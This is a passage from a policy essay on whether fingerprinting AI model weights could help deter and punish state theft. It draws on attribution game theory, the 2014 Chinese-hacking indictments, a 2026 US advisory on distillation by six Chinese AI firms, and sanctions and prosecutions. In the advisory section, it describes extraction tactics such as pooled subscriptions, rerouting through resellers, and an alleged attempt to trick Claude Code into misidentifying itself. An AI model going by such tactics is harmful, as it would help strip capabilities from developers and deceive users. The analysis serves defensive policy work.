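If the developer replaced its mark with a perfect one, which always survives and always convinces, the expected penalty for releasing a product would rise to about 265. The expected penalty for secret use would rise from 8 to 10.5, still far below the gain of 100. Even with the perfect mark, the chance of a secret copy becoming checkable would have to rise from 5% to about 48% before the state expected to lose by stealing it.

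### What the fingerprint adds

Suppose other evidence, such as malware or an informant's report, leads to punishment 15% of the time, independently of whether anyone recognises the copy. The state then faces an expected penalty of 60 even if the developer doesn't fingerprint the weights.

| | Without a fingerprint | With a fingerprint | Gain from the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a product | 60 | 230 | 150 |
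| Secret use | 60 | 67 | 100 |

The fingerprint determines whether the state is deterred in the case of the product, but it supplies only about a tenth of the threat against secret use. It could deter secret use only if other evidence had almost done so already. For example, if other evidence gave a 24% chance of punishment, the expected penalty would be 96 without the fingerprint and 102 with it.

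The two routes to punishment are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same government decides whether to respond in either case. If it is unwilling to confront the thief, better evidence of any kind will change little. But investigators may know who broke into a developer's network without knowing what the intruders took. A match could then prove that they stole the model's weights, the company's most valuable asset, and the government might respond more severely than it would to a routine intrusion.

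### How detecting more thefts can weaken deterrence

A government usually has several suspects, and its treatment of one affects the others. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model this with several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, which may point to the right attacker, point to the wrong one or suggest that nothing happened. The defender then chooses whether to retaliate, and against whom.

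In the model, an attacker loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains *y* by retaliating against the guilty party and loses 1 − *y* by retaliating against an innocent one. It therefore retaliates when the probability it assigns to a suspect's guilt exceeds 1 − *y*. An attacker goes ahead when its benefit exceeds the amount by which attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation.

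When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack more safely even if they have nothing to do with it. Some attackers exploit this. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

Better detection can make matters worse under these conditions. In an example from the article, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia each have a one-in-three chance of getting an opportunity to attack. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure of the culprit. It then improves its detection so that it no longer misses any Israeli attacks, but some of the newly detected ones appear to come from Saudi Arabia.

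| Attacker | Iran misses the attack | The attack looks Israeli | The attack looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Israel, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Before the improvement, Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia attacks at half of its own. An attack that looks Israeli is Israeli 76% of the time, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate. An attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi.

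After the improvement, if attack rates stayed the same, an attack that looks Saudi would have only a 38% chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for those attacks. Saudi Arabia no longer risks retaliation and attacks whenever it can. This lowers the chance that an Israeli-looking attack is really Israeli to 62%, so Iran stops retaliating for those too. Israel then also attacks whenever it can, and the overall chance of an attack rises from 43% to 67%.

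A better fingerprint could have a similar effect. Suppose a government punishes State A when a stolen model turns up at a firm there, but only if it is more than 75% sure that State A stole it. The current fingerprint recognises only unaltered copies. It has found ten, and State A stole eight of them. An improved fingerprint also finds five laundered copies, but State A stole only two of those, and the firms bought the other three from foreign criminals. If the government treats all 15 cases alike, its confidence in State A's guilt falls from 80% to 67%, and it stops punishing State A even for the unaltered copies.

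The government can avoid this by keeping unclear cases separate from clear ones, which should be feasible because investigators can usually tell an unaltered copy from a laundered one. In the model, a match that gives no clue to the thief does no harm if the government recognises that it gives none, because nobody would have faced retaliation if the theft had stayed hidden either.

Baliga and colleagues describe another way better evidence can backfire. Suppose the United States retaliates for attacks from North Korean servers, then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. When an attack from those servers lacks the snippet, American officials are now less sure who did it and retaliate less. In the article's numerical example, North Korea's rate of attack rises from 25% to 33%. Fingerprints could have the same effect, because a government that once acted on network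 evidence alone might start waiting for a match, which it would rarely get from a state that keeps its copy secret.

Other improvements always help in the model. One is reducing false alarms, which a fingerprint could do by showing that a suspicious foreign AI model is not a copy. Another is detecting attacks that could not be blamed on the wrong attacker. The harmful results also depend on attackers knowing what the defender can detect, so a secret improvement can't embolden them.

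*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) opens with a case much like a theft of weights. Someone steals the plans for a new fighter jet from an American contractor. The intrusion seems to come from China, but other countries could easily have made it look that way. The paper's practical advice is to promise harsh retaliation in clear cases and restraint in doubtful ones.

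### When blame does no harm to the thief

The model of imperfect attribution assumes that a defender that knows the culprit always gains something by retaliating, which is often untrue for espionage. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption in its "blame game", where the attacker may or may not be vulnerable to blame and the victim may or may not know whether it is.

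An invulnerable attacker always attacks, however good the evidence against it, but a vulnerable one holds back if it expects to lose more from blame than it gains from the attack. For example, if it would gain 100 from the attack and lose 400 from being blamed, it holds back when it sees more than a 25% chance that the victim knows enough to blame it. This assumes that a victim without that knowledge would stay silent.

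An uncertain victim has to weigh the risks of speaking. Let *v* be its belief that the attacker is vulnerable, *g* its gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, *c* the cost of blaming an invulnerable one and *n* the cost of saying nothing. It should speak when

*v* > (*c* − *n*) / (*g* + *c*)

If *g* is 40, *c* is 60 and *n* is 20, the victim government should accuse the foreign state when it is more than 40% sure that blame will hurt. If the developer then publishes a fingerprint match and the public demands a reaction, raising *n* to 50, the threshold falls to 10%. The match makes the government more willing to accuse the foreign state, but it doesn't make the accusation hurt that state more.

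Edwards and colleagues think public pressure led the United States to blame Russia after Russian hackers broke into the Democratic National Committee in 2016, although President Obama doubted that shaming would work on Russia's leaders. By contrast, when Israel had earlier destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, presumably because accusing Israel without responding would have made it look weak.

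The article concludes that better attribution rarely benefits a victim, and that the only effective way to deter an attacker is to reduce its gain or increase its loss. "Rarely" may be too strong, since in the article's own game better attribution can deter a vulnerable attacker that is unsure what the victim knows. But the conclusion holds for a state that expects to be identified and doesn't care.

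Victims may also have no suitable way to retaliate. American companies have industrial secrets that China or North Korea would value, but the reverse may not be true. Likewise, the leading developer's government would gain little by stealing the weights of a weaker model. The United States also regards economic espionage as illegitimate, so retaliating in kind would undermine its own position.

### The 2014 indictment and the 2015 understanding

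The best-documented attempt to deter a state from stealing commercial secrets by naming its hackers began in May 2014, when a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers*, lists 31 counts and names five companies and a trade union as victims. One officer allegedly stole Westinghouse's designs for the pipework of a nuclear power plant while the company was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned enterprise. These were the first American charges against a state's own personnel for this type of hacking.

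The charges described phishing emails, malware and internet domains that the officers allegedly used. Prosecutors did not have to find the stolen designs in a Chinese factory first. Any deterrent effect the case had came from evidence about the intrusions, and a similar case over stolen weights might not need a fingerprint either.

The United States then threatened a heavier penalty. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on people and companies that profited from cyber theft. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, news reports that summer suggested that the administration was about to impose them on senior Chinese officials and state-owned enterprises, shortly before President Xi Jinping's first summit in Washington. Nine days before the two presidents announced their agreement, Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional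 Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

China sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate. On 25 September Obama and Xi announced a legally non-binding understanding that neither government would steal intellectual property by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a commercial advantage.

Chinese intrusions did fall between 2014 and 2016. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye, examined 262 successful break-ins by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or working for its interests. FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% over two years.

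It is hard to credit the pledge with most of the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit. The timing fits the indictment better, but FireEye thought there were several causes. Xi was reorganising the army's hacking units and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private business. Security companies had also been publishing detailed accounts of Chinese operations since early 2013. Because these changes overlapped, we can't tell from this one episode how much each contributed.

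FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected, and some of the groups may have become harder to detect. If the true number of intrusions had halved while the share FireEye detected fell from 50% to 10%, its count would have dropped by the same 90%.

By late 2018, American officials were complaining again. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, and Bloomberg quoted him describing a resurgence over the previous year. Reuters reported that he also said the number of attacks was dramatically lower than before the agreement.

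Segal and Laskai offer two explanations. China may never have meant to stop stealing, and may have used the agreement to win diplomatic credit while it moved the hacking from the army's easily detected hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have kept to the agreement until the trade dispute with the Trump administration left it little reason to keep complying. Under the first explanation, naming the thieves mostly taught them to hide better, whereas under the second it deterred theft for as long as China valued good relations.

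### Did the indictments fail?

Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, call the policy "a magnificent failure", judged by its stated aims and the public record. An indicted hacker can't travel freely and may be somewhat embarrassed, while the Chinese state gains untold billions of dollars. They doubt that such small penalties could change a decision made at the top of government. In the invented example, if the state loses 5 from an indictment rather than 400, a theft worth 100 is worthwhile even when attribution is certain.

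They also think that naming a thief without punishing it can be worse than saying nothing. Other countries see the theft and the weak response, and conclude that the United States can't or won't defend itself. Secret retaliation doesn't change that, because those countries never learn of it. A developer that publicly announced a match could do the same damage if its government then did nothing.

Baliga and colleagues' model also suggests that giving a defender an additional, weaker way to retaliate can reduce deterrence, because the defender may use it when it would otherwise have used a stronger one. Indictments may have had this effect if they gave officials a way to look active without imposing sanctions. But if the realistic alternative was to do nothing, indictments did not reduce deterrence.

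Some who reply to the criticism accept much of it but propose a different test. In *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?*, Hinck and Maurer (2019) counted 24 American cases against 93 foreign nationals since 2013, covering both hacking and online influence operations. Few led to arrests. They agree that the charges had not hurt states enough to make them stop, but argue that charges can disrupt particular operations and deter some freelancers, who may want to travel to one of the more than 100 countries that have extradition treaties with the United States.

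*Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Bund, 2020) offers evidence of such disruption. Drawing on reports by the security company CrowdStrike, Bund notes that three Chinese groups, APT1, APT3 and APT10, stopped operating in their original form after criminal charges exposed them. Their members presumably had to find new tools and servers, and perhaps new colleagues. He also argues that failing to respond suggests to other states that they can steal without consequences. Even so, he thinks the 2014 charges brought a temporary reprieve at best.

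This kind of disruption matters less for a theft of weights than for ordinary espionage. Stealing designs and emails requires continuing access, so a group that loses its tools has its theft interrupted. Once a group has copied a model, it already has everything it needs to run it, so breaking up the group might protect the next model but would not reduce what the state gained from the stolen one.

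Experts have become more pessimistic about naming. In 2015, James Lewis, a prominent cybersecurity analyst, said that the indictments had had "an amazing effect in China". But OODA Loop (2024) quotes him as saying that naming "really doesn't have any effect", because the hackers' governments know that no action will follow.

### Why states tolerate espionage

Governments find it difficult to punish spying partly because they all do it. In 2015 the United States held that every state could be expected to hack for national security purposes, and that only theft for commercial advantage was unacceptable. Segal and Laskai point out that attacks on defence contractors, or on makers of technology with both civilian and military uses, might not breach that year's US-China agreement.

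A frontier model has both commercial and security uses. If a state gives stolen weights to a company that sells a chatbot, the 2015 pledge clearly covers the theft. If its intelligence service uses them to find security flaws or analyse intercepted messages, the state can present the theft as ordinary espionage. FireEye had similar trouble classifying thefts of navigation technology, and observed that it is often impossible to tell commercial from security espionage without seeing how the stolen data is used. A state that keeps the model secret therefore hides evidence both that it has the model and of which rule it broke.

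A state's own spying also weakens its case against others. FireEye describes how American pressure on China lost momentum in 2013 when Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of American surveillance. The Benton Institute's *The Chinese hacking indictments* summarises a commentary which warned that charging Chinese officers set a precedent for other countries to charge American ones.

A state that imposes serious penalties also risks retaliation. According to Goldsmith and Williams, the US Treasury had been able to impose sanctions for hacking since April 2015. By December 2018 it had done so in connection with Iran, North Korea and Russia, but not against China over commercial theft. Many American companies depend on the Chinese market, and the Treasury secretary reportedly blocked one sanctions proposal for fear of derailing trade talks. Retaliation can also target individuals. After Canada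 arrested a Huawei executive at American request, China detained a Canadian citizen, Michael Kovrig, which Hinck and Maurer say was widely seen as retaliation.

The possible gains are large by comparison. Segal and Laskai cite an independent commission's estimate that intellectual property theft costs the American economy more than $300 billion a year, with China responsible for 50 to 80% of it. China's share would be at least $150 billion, although the estimate covers all methods of theft and the amount is hard to measure. If penalties have not stopped thefts of pipe designs and chip technology, they are unlikely to stop a government that expects a stolen model to speed up its military research. In the invented example, increasing the gain from secret use from 100 to 1,000 would raise the penalty needed from about 5,000 to 50,000.

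### Why a state might still hold back

No state is confirmed to have stolen frontier weights, so past penalties may be a poor guide to how a victim's government would respond. A model that matters more to military power is worth more to a thief, but its theft also gives the victim more reason to respond. A cautious government considering theft might worry about a severe response even if it thought a mild one much more likely. A 90% chance of a penalty of 10 and a 10% chance of a penalty of 4,000 give an expected penalty of 409, close to the 400 in the example. That would be enough to deter open use of the stolen weights, but not secret use.

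The events of 2015 also give some support to the view that a credible threat can influence a major power. China sent a senior negotiator when it faced sanctions on important companies and officials, with a prestigious summit at stake. Bund stresses that the United States gave China the option of avoiding the sanctions by accepting a rule against commercial theft. The Stimson Center recommends lawful, proportionate consequences, including sanctions and diplomatic measures as well as indictments. Such threats are less effective when relations are already bad. Bund warned in 2020 that as the United States restricted technology sales to China, Beijing might feel it had less to lose by stealing.

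A thief also has to consider how the developer will respond. Banerjee points out that developers would tighten their security after discovering a theft. The thief could then lose its access even if no one identifies the thief and no government acts, because the developer only needs a match showing that the model is its own.

However, this gives a state more reason to hide a theft than to forgo it. Suppose continued access to a developer's network is worth 200 to the state, and the developer would close the breach if it recognised its model. By the table's first two steps, releasing a product would have a 78% chance of exposing the copy, an expected loss of 157, which is far more than the extra 50 the state would gain by using the model openly. Secret use would have a 4% chance of exposing it, an expected loss of 8, so the state would steal the model and keep it hidden.

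The same risk might persuade the state to leave a minor model alone and wait for a better one. An expected loss of 8 would deter it from stealing a model worth 5, but not one worth 100. The state might worry more about the developer noticing the copying, which could expose the intruder immediately, whether or not the weights are fingerprinted.

States also differ in how much an accusation could hurt them. A country that relies on American chips, cloud services or military protection could lose far more than a rival that already faces export controls. Baliga and colleagues advise a defender to direct its threats at the attackers it can most easily deter, who may not be the most aggressive. For frontier weights, these might include a friendly government whose intelligence service is tempted to help a national AI company. If that company released a product built on the stolen weights, a fingerprint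 could expose the theft to an ally able to punish the government.

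## How could a match support indictments, sanctions or public accusation?

Governments can respond to a theft of weights in ways that require very different amounts of proof. A diplomat can complain privately based on a suspicion, while a prosecutor has to persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt. Whatever the response, a fingerprint match supports the same claim, that the suspect model is the developer's, so it is most useful where the government has little else to prove.

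| Response | Who decides in the United States | Proof required | What a match adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private protest | White House or State Department | None in law | A specific fact to put to the other government |
| Public accusation | White House, intelligence agencies, FBI | None in law | Evidence that outsiders may be able to check |
| Sanctions and trade listings | State, Treasury or a committee led by Commerce | A reasonable basis, which may include classified evidence | Proof that a company holds or uses a stolen model |
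| Indictment | Prosecutors and a grand jury | Probable cause | Proof of what the thief took |
| Conviction | A trial jury, subject to the judge | Every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt | Proof of one element |

In the earlier example of the three suspects, investigators were 99% sure that the model on the rented server was a copy. If it was, they were 89% sure that State A had stolen it, so they were about 88% sure of the whole accusation. A perfect fingerprint test would have raised that only to 89%. Confidence of 88% might justify a protest and perhaps sanctions. American courts put no number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but 88% would fall well short of it, and prosecutors would also have to prove the guilt of a particular person.

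### When governments accuse in public

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* compares 164 official public accusations by four countries, 109 of them by the United States. Eichensehr (2020) argues that states should have a clear standard of evidence for such accusations, since international law on the question is unsettled.

*Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) describes how a government might work up to a public accusation. It first tells the other government privately that it knows about the intrusion and won't tolerate it. If that has no effect, it publishes the details to show that it is willing to escalate. A match would suit the private stage because it is specific. A diplomat could say that a certain company's product answers a question that only the developer's model should be able to answer. But the company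 could also use the warning to remove the fingerprint from its copy.

Egloff and Smeets argue that a government should first decide what it hopes to achieve with a public accusation, and then weigh its intelligence, the severity of the incident, its relations with the accused state and the steps it could take next. They reject the idea that more public accusation is always better. Timing also matters: the United States unsealed its 2014 indictment of five Chinese officers during preparations for a presidential summit, which made hacking a more urgent subject for the two governments.

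The value of a match depends on the government's goal. If the goal is to establish a rule against certain conduct, Egloff and Smeets think political espionage is a poor test case because most states engage in it, and that industrial espionage is a better one. A match in a commercial product would help here because it would show both that someone copied the model and that a company is making money from it.

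A match is much less useful for disrupting the hackers' operations. When the Swiss government published technical details of an operation by the group known as Turla, it may have forced the group to rethink its tools and servers. Other organisations can also use such details to search their own networks. A match doesn't show how the thieves got in, so publishing it wouldn't force them to change their tools or protect other victims.

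Governments often withhold their best evidence because releasing it would show a rival how they obtained it. A hacking group that learns it is being watched may change its methods or go quiet, which could also disrupt an allied agency's surveillance of the same group. An agency can sometimes learn more by watching how the hackers react, but a government with access to a rival's network will usually hesitate to risk that access for a public accusation.

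A Dutch case shows what a government can publish when it has no such source to protect. In April 2018, after a British warning, Dutch counter-intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague. The car held equipment for breaking into the organisation's network. In October the Dutch government displayed copies of the men's passports, photographs of the equipment and a receipt for a taxi from their barracks to Moscow airport. Russia denied the allegations. Egloff and Smeets judge that the Dutch and British lost little or no intelligence by going public. A similar display would have been much harder if the Dutch had learned the same facts by hacking Russian computers.

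### The September 2026 advisory

A government can also accuse companies in detail and show very little of its evidence. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing six Chinese AI companies of distillation rather than weight theft. According to the agencies, the companies sent millions of requests to American models through ordinary access routes, collected billions of tokens of output and trained their own models on that output.

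| Company | Period | American models allegedly distilled | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, 4o, 4 Mini, 4 Nano and GPT-5; Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal, writing and agent skills for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4, 4.5 and 4.5 Thinking, Opus 4.1 and Fable 5; GPT-3, 4o, 4o mini, GPT-5, 5 Codex, 5 Pro and gpt-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Image; Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 | Software engineering and mathematics, with Kimi K2 and K3 among the models trained |
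| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Opus and Sonnet; GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service and image creation for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 and Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; GPT-5 Mini, 5 Pro, 5.1, 5.1 Codex and 5.2 | Coding and agent skills for Step 4 |
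| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Billions of tokens of training data |

According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also allegedly sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the customers were, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies say MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of obtaining this data.

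The detailed entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot AI show much less of the evidence behind these claims. They contain no account names, sample requests or logs, cite no fingerprint match, and don't explain how the agencies know which answers went into which model.

Some of the details are also hard to reconcile. The agencies include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3. Moonshot AI's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. These oddities don't refute the main accusation, but to resolve them an outsider would need evidence that the agencies withheld.

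The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese state. They write that the companies acted "Likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that this is a hedged claim of awareness, not of direction. On researcher Jason Healey's ten-step scale of state responsibility, which Egloff and Smeets reproduce, a government that knows about private hacking and declines to act is third from the bottom, one step below a government that encourages it and four below one that orders it. A government accused of so little can easily deny involvement. If investigators found stolen weights at a Chinese company, a match would support about the same level of accusation against the government until they learned who had arranged the theft.

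The advisory urges American AI companies to take three immediate actions:

- detect suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use, such as new accounts that immediately use as much as they can
- subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data
- share intelligence with other developers, cloud providers and resellers, since each may see only part of a campaign

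OffSeq's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* reports that the agencies also recommend differential privacy, which here means adding measured noise to a model's outputs. The Next Web objects to secretly changing a suspected customer's answers, because a provider that suspects the wrong customer would give worse ones to someone who has no way of knowing. Developers who acted on a mistaken fingerprint match would at least have to make the accusation openly, so the accused could contest it.

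### China's reply and the penalties since

Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web asked all six companies for comment and received none. The next day Beijing also rejected the claims, according to the Associated Press (2026).

By mid-October the United States had not placed Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation, Zhou reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). American companies need a licence to export to the foreign organisations on this list, which the Commerce Department maintains.

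The US may have kept DeepSeek off its blacklist for diplomatic reasons rather than for lack of proof. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that an interagency panel had already approved DeepSeek for the list, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) dates the approval to 2025 and describes the companies as alleged national security risks, so distillation may not have been the reason for it. Still, a better fingerprint is unlikely to sway officials who hold back a penalty for diplomatic reasons after their own committee has approved it.

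In October the U.S. government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry opposed the order and described the American justification as "so-called national security concerns", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). A government can decline to buy a product without proving theft, so this kind of penalty doesn't require a fingerprint match.

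The advisory therefore suggests that a public accusation does not require a match, but it says less about whether a match would have made the accusation more effective. Several of the six companies publish their weights. If the American developers had marked their models' answers with one of the methods described earlier that pass the mark to a student model, independent researchers could have looked for it in the published models. If they had found it, the companies would have had to answer a result that others could reproduce.

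### Sanctions on those who benefit

A match could contribute more to sanctions than to indictments or public accusations, because the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, covers foreigners who have "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of American trade secrets. A company that runs a stolen model has benefited from the theft no matter who broke into the developer's network, so it matters less that a match is weak evidence of who the thief was.

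The government would still have to show that the company knew the weights were stolen, which a match can't do by itself. The company might have unknowingly downloaded a merged model that contained them. If the developer sent the company its evidence and asked it to stop using the weights, and the company continued, it could no longer plead ignorance.

The U.S. government first used the law on 24 February 2026. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes sanctions on the Russian Sergey Zelenyuk, his company (which trades as Operation Zero) and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. The sanctions were for brokering stolen secrets, so the law could presumably also reach someone who resold stolen weights.

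On 19 October the State Department used it against five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. One was Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding had founded. Another was MiraclePlus, a startup programme that had given Zhisuan its first funding in exchange for a stake, and the other three had links to MiraclePlus. None was among the six companies in the advisory. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling the sanctions "egregious" and promising unspecified "necessary measures".

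The law requires sanctions only once officials identify a culprit, and they took three years to make their first such finding. The penalty can also be mild. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Americans may not invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. A company with enough Chinese money might be barely affected. The US Treasury can go further under Executive Order 13694, Obama's 2015 cyber sanctions order. It used the order to block all the American property of Shanghai Heiying, a security company that it said had employed hackers backed by China.

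British ministers can impose cyber sanctions on anyone they have reasonable grounds to suspect was involved in a relevant attack, a far lower standard than a criminal court's. In March 2024 Britain and the United States both announced sanctions over APT31, a group that American officials link to a provincial office of China's Ministry of State Security. Export Compliance Daily's *US, UK Sanction Chinese Company, People for Cyberattacks* (2024) lists a Wuhan technology company among those associated with the group. These sanctions punish the intrusion, so officials need evidence about the hackers. A match would mainly show how much damage the hackers had done.

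The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, which Congress has considered, would create a public list of foreign organisations that extract capabilities from closed American models, and would authorise trade listings and sanctions against them, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). A House committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 in April (IAPS, *AI Distillation Attacks*). Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports it in principle but objects that its definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on breaches of a provider's terms of service. The definition would be less of a problem for stolen weights, since trade-secret law already fits weight theft better than it fits distillation.

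### Indictment and conviction

Three federal offences fit a theft of weights, and each asks for something that a match can't supply:

- Economic espionage requires proof that the accused took a trade secret knowing or intending that a foreign government or its agents would benefit. It carries up to 15 years in prison per count.
- Theft of trade secrets requires proof that the accused meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the owner would suffer. It carries up to 10 years per count.
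- Computer intrusion, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that the accused obtained information from a computer without authorisation.

Both trade-secret offences also cover a person who receives or keeps a secret knowing that someone stole it. A match would prove an important part of the case against that person. It would be less useful for a charge of computer intrusion, where prosecutors mostly need logs and evidence about the intruder's accounts.

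A grand jury hears only the prosecution's side and needs only probable cause to indict. Justice Department policy sets a higher standard for prosecutors, who should expect their admissible evidence to be enough for a conviction. They may never have to prove their case at trial against a foreign intelligence officer, who is unlikely to appear in an American court.

Ding did appear in court, and the result shows that the hardest part of such a case is proving that the defendant knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. While working at Google, Ding uploaded over two thousand pages of confidential material about the company's AI systems to a personal account, then founded a company in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts each of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions. The Next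 Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that Chhabria found enough evidence that Ding had taken the material, but not that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The trial had produced no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing.

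If Ding had stolen weights and prosecutors had found a perfect match in Shanghai, the match would have strengthened the part of the case they had already won. It could have helped prove intent only indirectly, for example if the copy had been found on a government server.

The date of the theft also became an issue. Prosecutors linked the espionage charges to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the documents to a personal computer. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* reports that Chhabria doubted prosecutors had presented a theft on that date to the jury. For stolen weights, a timestamp embedded in the copy could show the earliest date anyone could have taken it. Prosecutors would still have to show what the thief intended when taking it.

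On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, as Miller reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Seven weeks later the State Department sanctioned Ding's company. The department could do this despite the failure of the espionage charges because it did not have to prove that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government.

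A match would also face more scrutiny at trial than anywhere else. Federal judges decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear, and they consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong and whether other experts accept it. A test with no false matches in 107 comparisons would be a reasonable start, but defence lawyers would ask how it performs on models of frontier size. Their experts would want to see the key and perhaps the original weights. A court can order them to keep what they see confidential, but a developer may still not want to take the risk. Egloff and Smeets add that a government that has already declared someone guilty may prejudice a fair trial.

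### A match that outsiders could check

Outside court, a government may want evidence that convinces the public without exposing a source. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends "reasonable transparency" for public accusations. Whether a match can provide that transparency depends mainly on where the suspect copy came from.

Suppose an informant tells an intelligence agency that a foreign company's new product runs on stolen weights. The agency could pass the tip to the developer, which could run a black-box check on the product through an ordinary account. The government could then publish the result without mentioning the informant. The company might wonder why the developer had singled it out, so a developer that hopes to do this should test competing products routinely, so that one more test would not reveal that there had been a tip.

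Outsiders can repeat the check most easily if the company has published its weights. If the developer planted a mark, it could release the key, the detection program and the file whose hash it published before the theft. Anyone could then look for the mark without the developer's own weights, though the key would be of little use afterwards.

An intrinsic fingerprint is harder to check in public because the check usually requires both models. However, the ancestry tool by Bin Adil and Aamir reads only about 1 to 2% of the weights. A developer could publish a sample of that size, which would be far too small to run the model but large enough for researchers to compare with the suspect model. The accused company might reply that the developer had copied the sample from the company's published model. To rule that out, the developer would need to have published a hash of the sample before the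 company released anything.

If the company offers the model only as a paid service, outsiders may have just a few hours to test it before the company blocks the secret questions or replaces the model. Later failures would prove nothing, and the public would have to trust whoever had tested the service earlier. The developer should therefore recruit independent testers before making the accusation. It could give each a different set of questions, so that a leak from one would not spoil the others' results. Eichensehr favours having many separate bodies investigate attacks, inside and outside government, and thinks any new international organisation should add to these bodies rather than replace them. A match suits that arrangement better than an intercepted phone call, because a university or a sceptical foreign laboratory could run the test itself.

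A match is hard to use for indictments, sanctions or public accusation when a state keeps its copy secret. If American spies took a sample of weights from a closed military network, saying where they got it would reveal that they had access to the network. If they published only the sample, outsiders could confirm that it came from the developer's model, but not that it had ever been on the foreign network, because the developer could have supplied an identical sample from its own servers.

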